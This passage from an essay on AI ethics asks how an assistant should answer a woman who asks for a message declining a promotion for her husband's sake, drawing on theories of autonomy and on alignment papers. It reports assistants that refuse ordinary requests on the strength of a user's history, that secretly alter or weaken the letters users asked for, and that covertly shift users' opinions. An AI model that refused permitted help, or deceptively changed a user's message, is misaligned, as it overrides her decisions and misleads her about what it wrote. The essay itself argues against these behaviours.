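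Refusing also may not displace her decision more than secretly weakening the message does. A refusal is annoying and insulting, but she knows about it and can write the message herself. If the assistant weakens the message without telling her, she may send something she never decided to say.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang 2026) offers some evidence about this difference. It studies assistants that let their accumulated picture of a user override the user's current request. In an experiment with 360 participants, some had an assistant that openly resisted an instruction. Fewer of them completed the task, but the letters they did send followed the instruction. Others had an assistant that wrote a different letter, suspending an arrangement rather than canceling it. Task completion hardly fell, and 75 percent sent the suspension letter.

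That percentage overstates how many people acted against their own wishes, because some may have decided that suspension was fine. Only 11 participants sent the suspension letter even though they gave cancellation as their final intention. Still, anyone who checked only whether those 11 had sent a letter would have counted the task as a success. A woman turning down a promotion would find a change of tone even harder to notice than the word "suspend" in place of "cancel".

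Yang also collected public reports of assistants that used a person's history against her requests. In one, a user asked for a "final" image prompt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, diagnosed procrastination and refused to help. An assistant with a memory could treat deference similarly. If it once recorded that a user puts her husband first, it might question her when she later asked for a recipe he likes. Xu and colleagues therefore propose that any assessment expire with the situation that prompted it, and that users be able to dispute it. Both rules seem right, although a user can dispute an assessment only if the assistant tells her about it.

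### What each theory of autonomy would recommend

The philosophers in the table developed these theories without AI assistants in mind, so every entry is an inference. The inferences also need an extra assumption, because judging her wish doesn't by itself settle what anyone else should do.

| Theory | Reply it seems to favor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Write it | Nothing suggests that she is divided about her decision |
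| Christman | Write it, perhaps with a fact | She shows no sign of rejecting how she came to her view |
| Friedman | Write it, unless there are signs of coercion | The decision may express her deepest commitments |
| Meyers | Ask a question | Imagining herself in the job would exercise a skill that autonomy requires |
| Stoljar | Ask a question or offer a second version | She may have accepted a false norm about wives, though this gives nobody the right to overrule her |
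| Benson's later theory | Write it, and leave any question for her to answer or ignore | A refusal would suggest that she is unfit to answer for her own conduct |
| Westlund | Ask why his career comes first | Her answer would show whether she has any reasons besides his |
| Babbitt | No clear recommendation | More information would not change a person whose sense of self is servile |
| Oshana | Add facts about her options | Her power over her life depends on money, law and work |
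| Mackenzie | Depends on what she lacks | Facts may widen her opportunities, while a question may help her see herself as the one who decides |
| Narayan | Write it | She is an adult, and nobody appears to have coerced her |

Westlund's theory comes closest to giving the assistant a role. An AI assistant is now close to the question-asking machine that Christman imagined in his exchange with her. But Westlund doesn't require people to answer everyone, and a woman who has asked only for a short message might reasonably think that her marriage is none of the assistant's business. If she ignores a question about it, the assistant learns almost nothing about whether she would answer a friend.

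None of these theories supports secretly weakening the message. Even if her wish isn't her own, replacing it with the assistant's wouldn't make the message hers. On theories where autonomy involves skills or self-trust, deceiving her could do further damage, since she would have no chance to practice deciding and might later discover that she couldn't rely on her own messages.

### Whether an assistant should aim at what she wants

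Alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human aims or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gave an early argument that adaptive preferences are a poor target for alignment. A system that learned people's preferences from their choices would also learn how they had resigned themselves to having little. Drawing on Sen, Gabriel concludes that such a system could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

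Gabriel's argument about learning from behavior is strongest against systems that act on guesses about what people want. Suppose a job website stops showing a woman senior posts because she has turned down two promotions. It is treating her past choices as a fact about her, and she may never learn what she is missing. An assistant that writes the message she asked for is instead acting on what she says she wants on this occasion, and she can change her mind tomorrow. So someone could accept Gabriel's whole argument and still think that the assistant should write the message.

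The alternatives that Gabriel considers also have problems. An assistant could aim at what she would want if she were rational and well informed. But Gabriel points out that, on Hume's view of reason, a fully informed and rational person can have any goal, including a harmful one, which is close to Babbitt's point about the Deferential Wife. Or an assistant could aim at her objective interests, such as health, education, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. These seem to favor the promotion, but it is unclear how to compare the job with a marriage she values.

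Gabriel concludes that we should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. People disagree deeply about marriage, so a principle that told assistants either to encourage or to discourage wives from putting their husbands first would probably fail this test.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also reject preferences as the target. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on, and that other kinds of AI system should have different standards. A good human assistant who had to draft this message would probably draft it, and might say, "Are you sure? You'd be good at it." She wouldn't secretly change the wording or demand to know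 about her employer's childhood. A career coach might ask much more, because clients come for that.

This approach explains why the same question can be welcome in one setting and intrusive in another. Its weakness is that a role's standards can themselves reflect oppressive norms. For much of the twentieth century, many people would have said a good secretary was a woman who anticipated a man's wishes and kept her opinions to herself. Negotiation might correct such standards, but the least assertive people are likely to have the least influence on the result.

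### Helping her reflect

Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, are more optimistic about what a machine could do for someone whose relationships are oppressive. They think it could provide a "reflective moment" in which she can distinguish her own deeply held preferences from the expectations of people around her. Their example is a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion but can't discuss this with her family or most of her friends. A chatbot could help her think about what she wants, plan her finances and find out about clinics.

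The example is convincing partly because the woman already has a wish her community would condemn. The chatbot gives her somewhere to consider it. The woman with the promotion has expressed no such wish, and what she says matches what her family may have taught her. To help her in the same way, the assistant would first have to find out whether she also wants something different.

Kempt and colleagues use decision theory to explain which kinds of help are legitimate. A person facing a decision has a set of options, estimates how likely various events are, and rates each possible outcome. In their example, someone choosing health insurance thinks she has a 20 percent chance of falling ill. She rates a basic plan at 4 if she falls ill and 5 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8. A machine may help her work through these elements, for instance by correcting her estimate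 of the risk. It should not remove options or use rewards and penalties to change how much an outcome is worth to her.

By this standard, the assistant may tell the woman about remote work, which adds an option. It may also correct a mistaken belief about how often the company promotes people. But this might not help Helen, whose problem lies in the ratings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that taking the job is worth 9 to her and 3 to her husband, while declining is worth 2 to her and 8 to him. If she counted them equally, taking the job would score higher, 12 to 10. If she counts her own satisfaction at a tenth of his, declining scores higher, 8.2 to 3.9, so she would decline even if she had all the facts right.

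The assistant could prompt her to reflect by asking how much her own satisfaction counts, but it could not answer for her without replacing her values with somebody else's. Kempt and colleagues also accept that a machine does not really understand a user's character, since it matches what she types with patterns in its data. But they assume that good design and human oversight can deal with bias. The evidence on salary advice gives some reason to doubt this, at least for now.

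### Changing what she wants

Even a helpful question may change the woman's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems can't avoid such effects and should therefore keep them within limits. People's preferences have several layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and partly take shape through the tools they use. Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on how a system may influence them:

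- **Inner coherence:** the system should not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back, she should still support how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** the system should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and may help correct them.
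- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should preserve her future options.

Kanwal and Tran state the third constraint mathematically. At each step *t*, they measure the distance Δ(*t*) between what the person would be expected to want after using the system and what she would want under some baseline. The sum of these distances over time may not exceed a budget *B*, and no single distance may exceed a limit δ. A system that nudged the woman slightly every day for a year could stay below δ each time and still exceed *B*.

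The answer then depends on the baseline we compare the assistant with. If the baseline is no intervention, an assistant that leaves her deference alone has no influence to justify, however hard her family is pushing her to defer. If the baseline is a good career coach, the assistant may be allowed to challenge her quite a lot. Kanwal and Tran recognize this problem and say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's preferences "encode structural harm", for example through discrimination, and that intervention may then be necessary to preserve that person's agency. But this brings back the problem of detection, since somebody must decide which preferences encode such harm.

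The first two constraints have trouble with servility for much the same reasons as the procedural theories do. A woman who wants the job but believes in deferring to her husband could become more coherent by giving up her ambition. She might also later approve of an assistant's influence on her, whether it had made her more deferential or turned her into an ambitious manager.

The fourth constraint is more useful for the promotion request. Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement. So the assistant may correct the belief that a manager can't work part-time, but not the belief that a husband's career should come first. Stoljar would object that the second belief is also false. She may be right, but a company can check its part-time policy and has no comparable way to settle what spouses owe each other. This limit also protects Ruth, who could accept every relevant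 fact and still follow her church.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They warn that such a system could become paternalistic if it pushed users toward a narrow set of values and called this benevolence, so they propose letting people choose what it encourages. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes the system to help her live by her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals.

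Consent would make the stronger replies much easier to justify. A woman who has noticed that she always gives way to her husband could tell her assistant, "If I turn something down because of him, ask me whether I wanted it." The assistant would then be following her own instruction when it asked. However, Helen is unlikely to ask for this, because she sees nothing wrong with how she decides. She might also choose whatever setting her husband preferred. Guidance that requires consent can therefore help people who are already uneasy about their deference, but it offers little to those who are most servile.

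An AI that guides someone covertly risks changing her values inauthentically, a problem that her consent would remove. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) takes a historical view of authenticity and argues that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it. The paper describes an experiment in which people wrote posts about social media with the help of a biased writing assistant. Both the posts and the opinions the writers gave afterwards tended to reflect the assistant's bias. Only 10 percent of the writers noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 percent when it contradicted it.

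An assistant that made women's messages more assertive without telling them might change what some of them believe about work and marriage. Even if we preferred the new beliefs, the women would have acquired them from an influence they hadn't noticed, and critics make much the same complaint about their upbringing. If the assistant tells them it has suggested a firmer version, they can at least judge the suggestion.

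### The developers' rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its AI assistant, Claude, and is used in Claude's training. Under this document, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and should voice any concerns without overriding her. It should also care about her long-term wellbeing, but the document treats paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should not deliberately give a weaker result while pretending to have done its best.

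For the promotion request, these rules fairly clearly forbid secretly weakening the message. They seem to favor writing it, with room for a brief fact or question. Similarly, the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, told models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. It counted selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as steering.

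The constitution leaves harder judgments to Claude. One of its tests for healthy reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. This is a procedural test, and Helen could pass it as easily as she passes Frankfurt's. The concern for her long-term wellbeing might still lead Claude to worry about her, but Claude would then need some view of how a career compares with a contented marriage. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always meet the constitution's ideals.

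### Compliance, scale and the company's own values

The best argument for doing more than writing the message is that an assistant that never raises a question makes deference easier, even if it has no view about whether deference is good. Without an assistant, the woman might have struggled with the wording, shown a draft to a friend, and heard the friend say, "But you wanted that job." The assistant removes this delay by writing a gracious refusal in seconds. If many women do the same, their bosses may conclude that women don't want promotions.

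This argument supports the assistant doing what the friend would have done, which is to ask a question or mention a fact. It doesn't support giving her request less weight because the wish behind it seems to come from oppression. The friend would still expect her to send whatever message she chose. The friend would also know her far better than the assistant does, so the assistant has reason to be more hesitant.

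An AI assistant's mistakes are more serious because it handles so many requests. At the invented rates used earlier, a million requests would produce 90,000 false flags. An aunt who disapproves of deferential wives can lecture only a few nieces, and they can ask other relatives what they think. If a handful of companies supply most assistants, a single rule about suspicious wishes would affect women in many countries at once. Buijsman and colleagues note that language models tend to reflect American values, so women elsewhere may be especially likely to pick up values that don't fit their own commitments.

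A rule that lets operators discount wishes they attribute to bad socialization also lets them choose which wishes to suspect, so its results depend on whether their views are sound. Suppose a government believed that foreign television had indoctrinated its women into wanting careers. It could order AI assistants to question any woman who accepted a promotion and to weaken her acceptance letter. Officials could say that her wish came from socialization, that she couldn't see its influence, and that they were restoring her true preferences. We can reply that their view of women is false, and Stoljar's theory explains well why, but the government would still control the assistant.

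Discounting might also teach users to say less. If mentioning her husband leads to questions, the woman may next time ask only for "a polite message declining a promotion". The assistant would then write the message without comment and know even less about her situation, which could matter a great deal if she were afraid of her husband. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about restrictions on listed groups, since users learn which disclosures trigger them.

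On balance, the assistant should write the message as Helen asked. It may then add one useful fact or one open question, which she can ignore, if it would do the same for a man who put his wife's career first. This will do little for Helen, who may answer that her husband's career has always come first and then send the message. To do more, the assistant would have to rely on a diagnosis it can't make reliably or take over a decision she is entitled to make.

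### Signs of present danger

Suppose the woman adds, "He'll hurt me if he finds out I even considered it." The assistant no longer has to infer anything about her upbringing to see a reason for concern. Her husband may be a danger to her today, whether she learned to defer as a child, married him knowing his views, or has been planning to leave for months.

Xu and colleagues say that when people make choices under domestic violence, cultural pressure or deprivation, a system should avoid becoming an instrument of the coercion and should keep options visible where it can. They warn that someone under coercion may state her decision firmly, and conclude that "surface consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy". This goes a little too far, since they also want systems to treat a user's own description of her situation as evidence. A firm statement is surely some evidence, though weak if she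 has reason to be afraid.

Refusing to write the message would leave the woman to face her husband without it, even if writing it might serve his coercion. Like Dana, she probably knows better than anyone what will keep her safe tonight, and turning down the job may be part of that. The assistant should write the message if she still wants it, and should also respond to the threat.

Her husband may be able to read the conversation, so the assistant could first ask whether it is safe for her to talk and mention that he might see the screen. It could then tell her how to reach a domestic violence service confidentially and explain that an advocate there can help her plan even if she doesn't want to leave. It shouldn't tell her to confront him or insist that she leave at once, because either could put her in more danger.

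If a user is in immediate physical danger, for example because a man is outside her door threatening her, Xu and colleagues say the system should interrupt the conversation, state the urgency plainly and tell her how to get emergency help. Anthropic's constitution likewise tells Claude to give basic safety information or point people to emergency services when a life is at risk. Xu and colleagues worry more about soothing replies than unkind ones, because a soothing reply can acknowledge someone's distress so well that she puts off acting. Similarly, the assistants van Nuenen tested often recognized harm without encouraging anyone to act.

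An assistant will sometimes misread danger too. A woman might write that her husband will "kill" her for forgetting his birthday. If the assistant asks whether she means it literally, or mentions a helpline she doesn't need, she loses a few seconds and keeps control of her decision. If it misses a real threat, she could die. The assistant can therefore act on much weaker evidence of danger than it would need to treat a wish as the product of oppression. It also doesn't have to choose between theories of autonomy first. If Ruth's husband began to hit her, she would need the same help as Dana, and she could accept it without changing her mind about who should decide where the family lives.
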